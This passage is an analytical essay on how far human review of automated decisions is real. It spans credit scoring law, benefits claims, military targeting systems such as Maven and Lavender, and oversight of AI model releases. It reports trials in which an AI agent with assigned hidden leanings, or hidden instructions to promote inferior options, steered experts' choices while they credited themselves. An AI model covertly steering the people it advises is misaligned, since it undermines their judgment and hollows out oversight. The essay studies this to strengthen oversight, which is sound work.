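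In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost every instance. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

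By the same reasoning, the software's recommendation on Ms Reed's claim could be the legally relevant decision, even though an officer then clicked to approve it. The ruling does not specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, so national courts have to decide that from the facts.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The rules allow solely automated decisions more widely than before, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, and keep the rights to human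 intervention and to contest the result. The government can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a minister who claims that people make the decisions may also help set the legal definition of human involvement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU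 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

| Condition | GDPR guidelines | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reviewer considers all the relevant data | Overseer can interpret the output and knows the system's limits |
| Time | Not named | Not named, though the overseer must have "necessary support" |
| Competence | Required | Required, with training |
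| Power to refuse | Authority to change the decision | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output |
| No penalty for refusing | Not named | Not named |

Ordinary managers control reviewers' time and penalties through quotas and performance targets. A court could still consider both, since a reviewer with no time has little actual influence. But an agency that used either text as a checklist could satisfy every item without changing its quota of sixty.

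### The trial in which analysts followed a coin toss

A person may also meet the conditions fairly well and still make the choice the software suggests. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested whether experts who work with an AI agent make the important choices themselves. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises the results.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each specialist used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend what to do with it. They had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and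 expert judgment*). The others were how to compare the farms, which farms to cover and how to weight the data.

A coin toss determined which answer the agent would favour for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. The participants did not know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its assigned answer but, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, it had to change position if the evidence contradicted that answer.

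On the four analytical choices, participants chose the answer the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been 50 per cent whatever the analysts' own preferences, because a coin toss decided which answer the agent favoured. For example, if 70 per cent of them would have chosen yield per hectare without advice, the agent would match 70 per cent of them when it favoured that answer and 30 per cent when it favoured the alternative, which averages 50. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative, so in Dahl's terms its power over these choices was 0.72, on a scale where a threat that always works scores 1.

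According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, agreement ranged from 81 per cent on which farms to cover to 92 per cent on the productivity measure. Analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued for its own switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6 per cent when it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, against 36 per cent when it favoured something else. The main estimate, 17 percentage points, fell short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.069), although TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the researchers used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. By this stage the analysts had calculated how much the programme raised productivity and could compare the result with the cooperative's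 threshold.

But the earlier choices had helped to produce that result. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme using only the coin tosses for the four analytical choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. An analyst could weigh the final numbers carefully and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the coin tosses.

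#### What the comparison can support

The trial had no randomly chosen group that worked without AI, but Mediafax reports that 11 further analysts chose to do so. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The 11 had less experience on average, so these differences could come from the people rather than the agent. The trial also had no group that received the same one-sided arguments from a human colleague, so it cannot show that experts defer to AI more than to a person.

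Several features of the design probably raised the 86 per cent figure. The researchers strengthened the agent's leanings to measure their effect and, according to Obozrevatel, warned that everyday influence may be weaker. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the study covered only one task. No real farmer stood to lose anything, and because both answers were always defensible, an analyst who gave way did not make a mistake. Anthropic makes the agent and ran the study, so an outside team should repeat it.

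TecnoAndroid objects that following a sensible argument is not the same as giving up one's independence. This is fair, and it separates two problems that the term "rubber stamp" covers. An approver may ratify the agent's choice without forming a judgement, or an analyst may form a judgement because the agent was persuasive. In the second case, the agent's leaning still determined what the analyst concluded. The trial's results don't show how many participants belonged to each group. Either way, the coin determined most of the analytical choices, so a leader who wants to show that people determine the outcome has to rule out both problems.

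*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the 86 per cent as a reason to think that "formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision" when AI companies approve consequential steps such as releasing a model. The conclusion is reasonable, but the figure comes from choices made during the analysis. The agent's direct influence on the recommendation, the closest thing in the trial to a final yes or no, was much smaller and statistically uncertain. The trial is better evidence that whoever shapes the analysis can determine what the final decision-maker is asked to approve.

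Two other studies used bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Some consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others one with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. The hidden instruction raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times, and at least three-quarters of the people who received the bad advice still called the adviser helpful. TecnoAndroid reports five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, with 3,132 participants, who could always answer "I don't know". Wrong suggestions from an AI made them much less willing to give that answer, and accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI. Paying for correct answers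 and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

The participants in these experiments were not officials and were not deciding about someone else's rent. But they were free to reject the advice, and in the second set they had money at stake. A guaranteed right to refuse advice is of limited use when the person sees no reason to refuse it.

### "Humanwashing" and fictional oversight

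Participants in Anthropic's trial did not reliably report how much they had deferred to the agent. Most remembered their choices accurately, but 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of AI in ordinary workplaces. They mean that an organisation can keep a human reviewer on paper who lacks the time, evidence or authority to do the job. Like Lord Sales, they expect a long run of good answers to breed too much trust, and they add that serious failures may be too rare to correct it. Their recommendations include a popular remedy, a field in which reviewers justify each decision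 in their own words. If reviewers behave like the analysts, many will fill the field with the software's reasons, and an auditor will read them as proof of independent thought. This would be harder to do if reviewers had to complete the field before seeing the software's recommendation. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework and do not estimate how common fictional oversight is.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined the title of *Humanwashing* by analogy with "greenwashing". It refers to language that uses the presence of a human to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing its drawbacks. Their main target is the phrase "human in the loop". In engineering, a control loop carries readings from a sensor to a controller and instructions back to the machine, so a person in the loop can correct the machine on the next pass. A decision about a loan or a benefit claim has no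 such next pass. In an office, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending her information, usually without expecting her to act. Somebody who hears that a human is in the loop may assume that a person controls the decision, when the institution has only promised that a person receives the information.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. They conclude that if the human has no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing. That conclusion is a little hasty, since an agency may have good reviewers whose effect it has never measured. Still, their approach puts the burden of proof on the organisation that makes the claim, as the Amsterdam judges did.

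Wilson and colleagues are less convincing when they use a review of more than a hundred studies to suggest that better AI may lead to worse outcomes. The review, by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that when AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. But that standard rises as the AI improves. If a reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, a new AI system 90 per cent and the two together 85 per cent, the pair does worse than the AI but still much better than the reviewer alone. Wilson and colleagues also write as if human involvement removed all protection under the GDPR. It can remove the specific protections of Article 22, but people may still ask for their data and have errors corrected.

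All five conditions concern the reviewer, but Ms Reed also has an interest in how the decision is made. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises work on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system, because it also matters whether the person affected has a chance to understand and question the decision. If the agency had written to Ms Reed before refusing her claim, she could have sent the letter herself, and the officer would have needed no special skill to find it.

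### Ministers have always signed what officials draft

Governments relied on drafts written by others long before computers, and English law accepted this in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Officials had requisitioned a food company's factory under wartime emergency powers, and the company objected that the people who legally held those powers had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many powers to exercise them all in person, so a responsible official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. If a minister can lawfully decide without having seen the file, it seems odd to demand more of a benefits officer because software wrote the summary.

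The objection correctly treats ratification as an old habit. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal ratifies her subordinate's proposals with no AI involved. But *Carltona* makes an official's decision the minister's in law, so it presupposes that an official made one. It does not show that the minister personally considered each case. Lord Greene added that a minister who gave the work to someone too junior to do it competently would have to answer for that as well. When software prepares a refusal and an officer ratifies it, the law can attribute the result to the minister even if nobody in the department has considered the claim.

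Officials also differ in their preferences. If a hundred analysts advise a hundred ministers, some will prefer yield per hectare and others yield per unit of cost, and their leanings will partly cancel out. Anthropic's researchers reproduced this variety by tossing a coin for each participant. A government that gives every department the same model removes this source of variety. If the agent's influence were as strong as in the trial, about 86 in a hundred analyses would use the same measure, and no minister would see anything unusual in her own papers. Departments already share some habits, so this is a difference of degree, but a single supplier can spread a leaning much further than a single permanent secretary can.

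Drafts were also slow to write. An official might spend a day on a paper that a minister could read in ten minutes, so a conscientious minister could keep up. Software eliminates most of the writing time but doesn't make careful reading any faster.

An agency can test software in a way it could never test a civil servant, by running it on a thousand old claims, changing one fact in each and seeing whether the recommendation changes. That is a good reason to test it, and perhaps to rely on it. Parliament has already allowed for such reliance in the benefits system. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make many of the minister's decisions. An agency using that power can say openly that a computer decided the claim and name the officer responsible for the computer, without pretending that the officer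 considered the claim.

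## The claim that people make lethal decisions in war

American military leaders insist that no computer decides whom to bomb. Admiral Cooper made his promise about final decisions in a post on X on 11 March 2026, eleven days after the United States began striking Iran. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also quotes his next sentence, which says that AI tools can turn processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports that Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and "AI is not making lethal decisions".

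Cooper promised that a person would authorise each strike. The word "final" still allows software to gather the information, prepare the options and recommend one, and his remark about seconds suggests that it does much of this. Hegseth was describing how decisions are made, and his claim was broader because he did not limit it to final decisions. If a commander merely approved a strike that software had recommended, Cooper would have kept his promise, but Hegseth's statement would be hard to defend.

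Hegseth also told the senators that "we follow the law", which adds little. Lyngaas explains that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and for limiting civilian casualties as far as feasible, but doesn't explicitly limit where in the process they can use AI.

### Human judgment and human control

Pentagon policy is not much more specific. Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting.

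Because the rule is about design, a weapon can comply even if its operators never exercise the judgment the design allows. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a program that compiles target lists but does not launch weapons. The Pentagon's 2020 guidelines cover AI in general, but Lyngaas notes that they rely on almost the same phrase.

Many of the governments and campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer the term "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group says a person needs to understand what the weapon will do, have accurate information about the place where it will operate, and be able to intervene in time. A ship's captain who switches on a defence system and lets it shoot at any incoming missile for the next hour has exercised judgment over the use of force, because she decided that the danger justified doing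 so. Whether she has meaningful control depends on how well she can predict what the system will shoot at and whether anyone can stop it if an airliner appears.

A person can also have control without exercising judgment. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the United States argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgment, if he pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommended. This is a good argument, and it applies to the Pentagon's own assurances. When CNN asked about the legal guidance on AI in war, a Pentagon official replied that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but this would be true even if the operator approved every strike by reflex.

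### How a target reached the commander

The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, that is ten times as many as was possible before Maven.

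Maven combines images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, it draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. A user selects the target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Maven can also rank the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can have it list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. By ranking targets and weapons, Maven prepares options and recommends some of them, as the benefits software did for Ms Reed's officer.

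People still review the work at several points. Analysts check the labels the software puts on images. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that American doctrine then involves imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, the operational commander and finally the launch crew. Maven sits between the first intelligence and the later reviews, so the lawyer and the commander may be checking each other's work with information from the same system.

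Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, had licences for Maven by early 2026. Several headquarters led by three- and four-star officers now brief directly from its displays instead of preparing slides. Previously, staff at different commands planned air strikes using their own spreadsheets, and someone working from an old copy could leave a site on the target list after others had moved it to the no-strike list. A shared system makes that mistake less likely, but if the shared record is wrong, everyone who consults it sees the same error.

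The planning cycle for air strikes is meant to take 72 hours, including about 24 to develop and prioritise targets. Officials involved in a Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it cites in support cover only targets, staff and speed, not how often the decisions were right.

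### How much time a reviewer could have had

Suppose that N people review targets, each for h hours, and that k of them must check each of T targets. If they do nothing else, the average time for each check, in minutes, is:

t = 60Nh / Tk

The table uses 1,000 targets. The staffing figures are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Reviewers | Hours each works | Checks per target | Average time per check |
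|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 3 | 4.8 minutes |
| 200 | 12 | 3 | 48 minutes |

The first row describes a single commander who approves every strike and works around the clock, and the last describes a staff with time to read each file properly. Both are compatible with 1,000 targets in a day, so that figure alone cannot show whether the reviews were hasty or careful.

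Staff had prepared many of the targets before the war, some of them years before, so the first 24 hours were not the only time available to check them. But the 1,000 includes only targets that US forces struck. If reviewers rejected one candidate for every one they approved, they would have had half as much time for each check as the table suggests. They may also have divided their time unevenly, spending an hour on a command bunker in a city and ten seconds on a radar in the desert, which an average would not show.

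The military has published a goal that is easier to assess. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, with one person considering each target, they would have 72 seconds per decision. This goal was for artillery units and does not describe what happened over Iran.

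Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. With the same staff and the same number of checks, all the times in the table would fall by four-fifths. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding, which is likely if the number of reviewers has not grown with the number of targets. Duty rosters, the number of checks required for each type of target, and Maven's record of when each user opened and approved a file would show whether it has. But Maven's record would show only how long a file was open, not whether the reviewer questioned anything in it.

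### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. They described Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

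According to the investigation, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved its wider use. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people it marked would be marked wrongly. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom Lavender had mistaken for a fighter, but not a man. The officer could have refused any target, but the check he described gave him almost no grounds to refuse. If his account is accurate, the decision that mattered was the army's earlier judgment that the software was reliable enough.

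The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that military directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial that Lavender identifies people directly contradicts the officers, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the system. The point about directives is compatible with the officers' account, because an army can require independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. The officers spoke anonymously, and others may have taken longer, so the 20-second figure is evidence of how some reviews went rather than an average for the whole war. It is also weak evidence about American practice, because Lavender reportedly marked individual people, while many of the American targets on the first day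 were fixed sites that analysts had chosen long before.

### The school in Minab

One of those sites was the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February two American Tomahawk missiles hit it and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound.

Everyone who has described the targeting agrees that the information was out of date. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that military planners use for targeting. By March, people briefed on a preliminary inquiry were saying that Central Command,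 which runs US operations in the Middle East, had drawn up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relayed this from the New York Times.

Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor that humans were to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The compound had probably been on a list that Central Command built over decades and whose entries lawyers scrutinised. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked.

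Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave Bloomberg a broader explanation in September. They agreed the intelligence was stale, but said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had warned in July that staff might check less because they assumed the software "already cross-checks everything".

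Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that an automated check was feasible, but not that Central Command had good reason to think Maven was already doing one.

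These accounts are compatible, since some people created the bad record and others, working fast, trusted it. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on what went wrong inside Central Command, because they took part in the investigation and spoke months later than Semafor's. But they were also anonymous and said they could share only some of what they knew.

More time would not necessarily have saved the school. A reviewer could have spent an hour on the file in Maven without finding the 2019 note. Time would have helped if someone had used it to order an image comparison or search the internet, where the school was easy to find.

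In earlier operations, a civilian-harm team might have done so. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not required but had become routine, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

Nobody in these accounts claims that software authorised the strike, so Cooper's assurance about final decisions is probably true of Minab. But having a person make the final decision did not help, because whoever approved the target lacked the fact that would have justified refusing it. The approval therefore failed the first of the five conditions for a real decision. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, reaches a similar conclusion. She objects to blaming AI for the strike because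 the Pentagon designed the process in which people used it, but she also denies that a human in the loop is a solution. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after their combat system had mislabelled it as a fighter, even though they had data in front of them that contradicted the label.

#### The official findings

The Pentagon has not published its findings. In March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike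 past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers intend to hold the report at least until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. According to the Los Angeles Times, it found that US forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm that their target was a military site, and it judged this to be worse than negligence. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes, specifically indiscriminate attacks. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the report is not binding, but it is the only official finding so far made outside US control. It addresses whether US forces did enough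 checking, not whether a human or a machine made the choice.

### Secrecy and the double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes two layers of concealment. Some AI systems are black boxes because even their users cannot fully explain their results. National security agencies are also black boxes because they classify what they do. When an agency uses one of these systems, outsiders cannot see how officials used the output, and the officials may not know how the software produced it. Congress, the courts and the public then struggle to tell whether the agency is acting lawfully and competently.

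Minab illustrates both layers. Bloomberg's sources said that the site went into Maven with other potential targets and "ultimately emerged" among those recommended for the first day. They did not say how much the software contributed to that choice. The investigators may know, but their report isn't public.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which signs make Maven select a building could hide or fake them. But that does not justify withholding everything about a strike that has already happened. The Pentagon could say how many people approved the Minab target, what records they had and when each person looked at them, without revealing how the software recognises a missile launcher. It could also plant known errors among practice targets and publish how many the reviewers caught.

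The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. Officials have told Bloomberg that the report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing. Under the House wording, the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon treated the report as finished.

Deeks suggested in an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), that technology companies might partly check secret programmes because they know things the public does not. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested that idea. Anthropic's model Claude provided Maven's language functions, and Lyngaas's sources say the military used it in the Iran war to sift data and flag potential targets. The company's contract barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic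 surveillance. When they renegotiated, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic has challenged the label in court, with mixed results so far, according to CSIS.

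Even if Anthropic had won the argument, its rule against fully autonomous weapons would have required human control only at the last step. Claude could still have summarised intelligence or suggested targets, provided that a person approved the strike. The company also had little way of finding out what happened in practice. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Crootof argues that the public should not depend on suppliers to police military AI, since they usually want to please their customer. The dispute supports her argument, because Anthropic did object, lost its place as a supplier, and still could not see what the military was doing.

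### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, and neither government accepted inspections or any other way of checking it.

It is hard to see what they could have offered. Satellites can count missile silos, but to confirm that a person decides whether to launch, inspectors would need to examine warning software, launch procedures and communications. Governments guard these more closely than almost anything else, because an enemy who understood them might be able to disable them. Engineers could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. China had also suspended its arms control talks with the United States four months earlier, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

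An official in either country who opposes automating a launch can still cite the statement, and diplomats can try to build on it. Both governments also have a strong reason to comply, since no leader wants to lose the power to start or prevent a nuclear war. But that reason existed before the meeting in Lima, so each side learned little from the statement that it could not have guessed.

The wording of the Lima statement is also narrow, because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Suppose warning software mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, and a president with a few minutes to respond believes the warning and orders a strike. Both leaders' promise would still be kept, because a human controlled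 the decision.

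## Who can stop the release of an AI model

Disputes over the release of an AI model are usually about which humans could have stopped it, rather than whether a human or a machine made the decision. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic both have boards and other bodies with powers over their executives.

A legal power to intervene is formal authority to give an order such as "do not release this model". The power survives use if the order holds when people resist it and whoever gave it can still give another. Documents can prove that the legal power exists, but whether it would survive use depends on how staff, investors and executives respond, which a charter cannot control.

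### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me; I think that's important." The board later fired him, and Analytics India Magazine then reproduced the remark. Altman was right about the board's legal power. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's directors controlled the business without answering to shareholders. Fortune (2023) quotes the company's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

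The directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fortune relays an Axios report that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, heard the news one minute before the public. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). Several senior people resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly took over before the company named Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, as chief executive. Quartz reports that Altman later said he was invited back almost immediately, and that Shear's appointment made him angrier than anything else in that period.

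On Monday Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed. Employees revolted and investors pressed for Altman's return. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had played a major part in dismissing Altman, signed a letter supporting his reinstatement. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

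The directors had the right they claimed, and they used it. Microsoft and the employees had no vote, but the directors could not run OpenAI without them. Murati later testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The fallback, in the terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, was that the directors might have no company left to govern if they held firm.

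The directors may have been partly responsible for this. Murati wanted Altman to stay and pressed them for a fuller justification. Their decision might have held if they had warned OpenAI's largest investor and given the staff detailed reasons, so the episode does not prove that every such power must fail. But anyone who relied on Altman's accurate statement about the board would have wrongly predicted who would be running OpenAI a week after the dismissal.

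### What the review and the trial established

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The crisis therefore tested the directors' power to remove a chief executive but not their power to block a dangerous model.

Witnesses said more under oath in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, came to trial. Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Fortune (2026). Other witnesses described Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Musk's lawyer put such accusations to Altman, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them.

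Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with the board. Helen Toner, another former director, had already said in a podcast that the board learned of the release on Twitter, according to the journalist Shibu. If they are right, the board could not have used its legal powers to stop the release, because the directors did not know about it in time to object.

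*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's deposition testimony about a different check, an internal safety board that reviewed new models. She said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. An executive who can persuade colleagues that a review is unnecessary can avoid it without overruling the reviewers.

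These witnesses were not neutral. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati has founded an AI company. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. But his case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman kept the board informed. The strongest evidence on that question is that Toner and Zilis agree about ChatGPT.

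### OpenAI's rules since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 per cent of the corporation but controls who sits on its board. OpenAI agreed to conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to avoid an objection from that office. A separate company policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers the routine decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

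| Who | Power over a release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Assesses risks and recommends safeguards | Preparedness Framework |
| Chief executive, or someone he designates | Decides whether the model is safe enough to release | Preparedness Framework |
| Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board | Can require safeguards or halt the release | Board resolution of 2024, a contract and the memorandum |
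| Foundation's board | Can appoint and remove the commercial company's directors | Special shares, known as Class N |

Ordinarily, Altman or his designee decides. The committee can intervene even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, its members and the commercial directors may consider only OpenAI's mission (to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity), not what shareholders stand to earn. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Route Fifty that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

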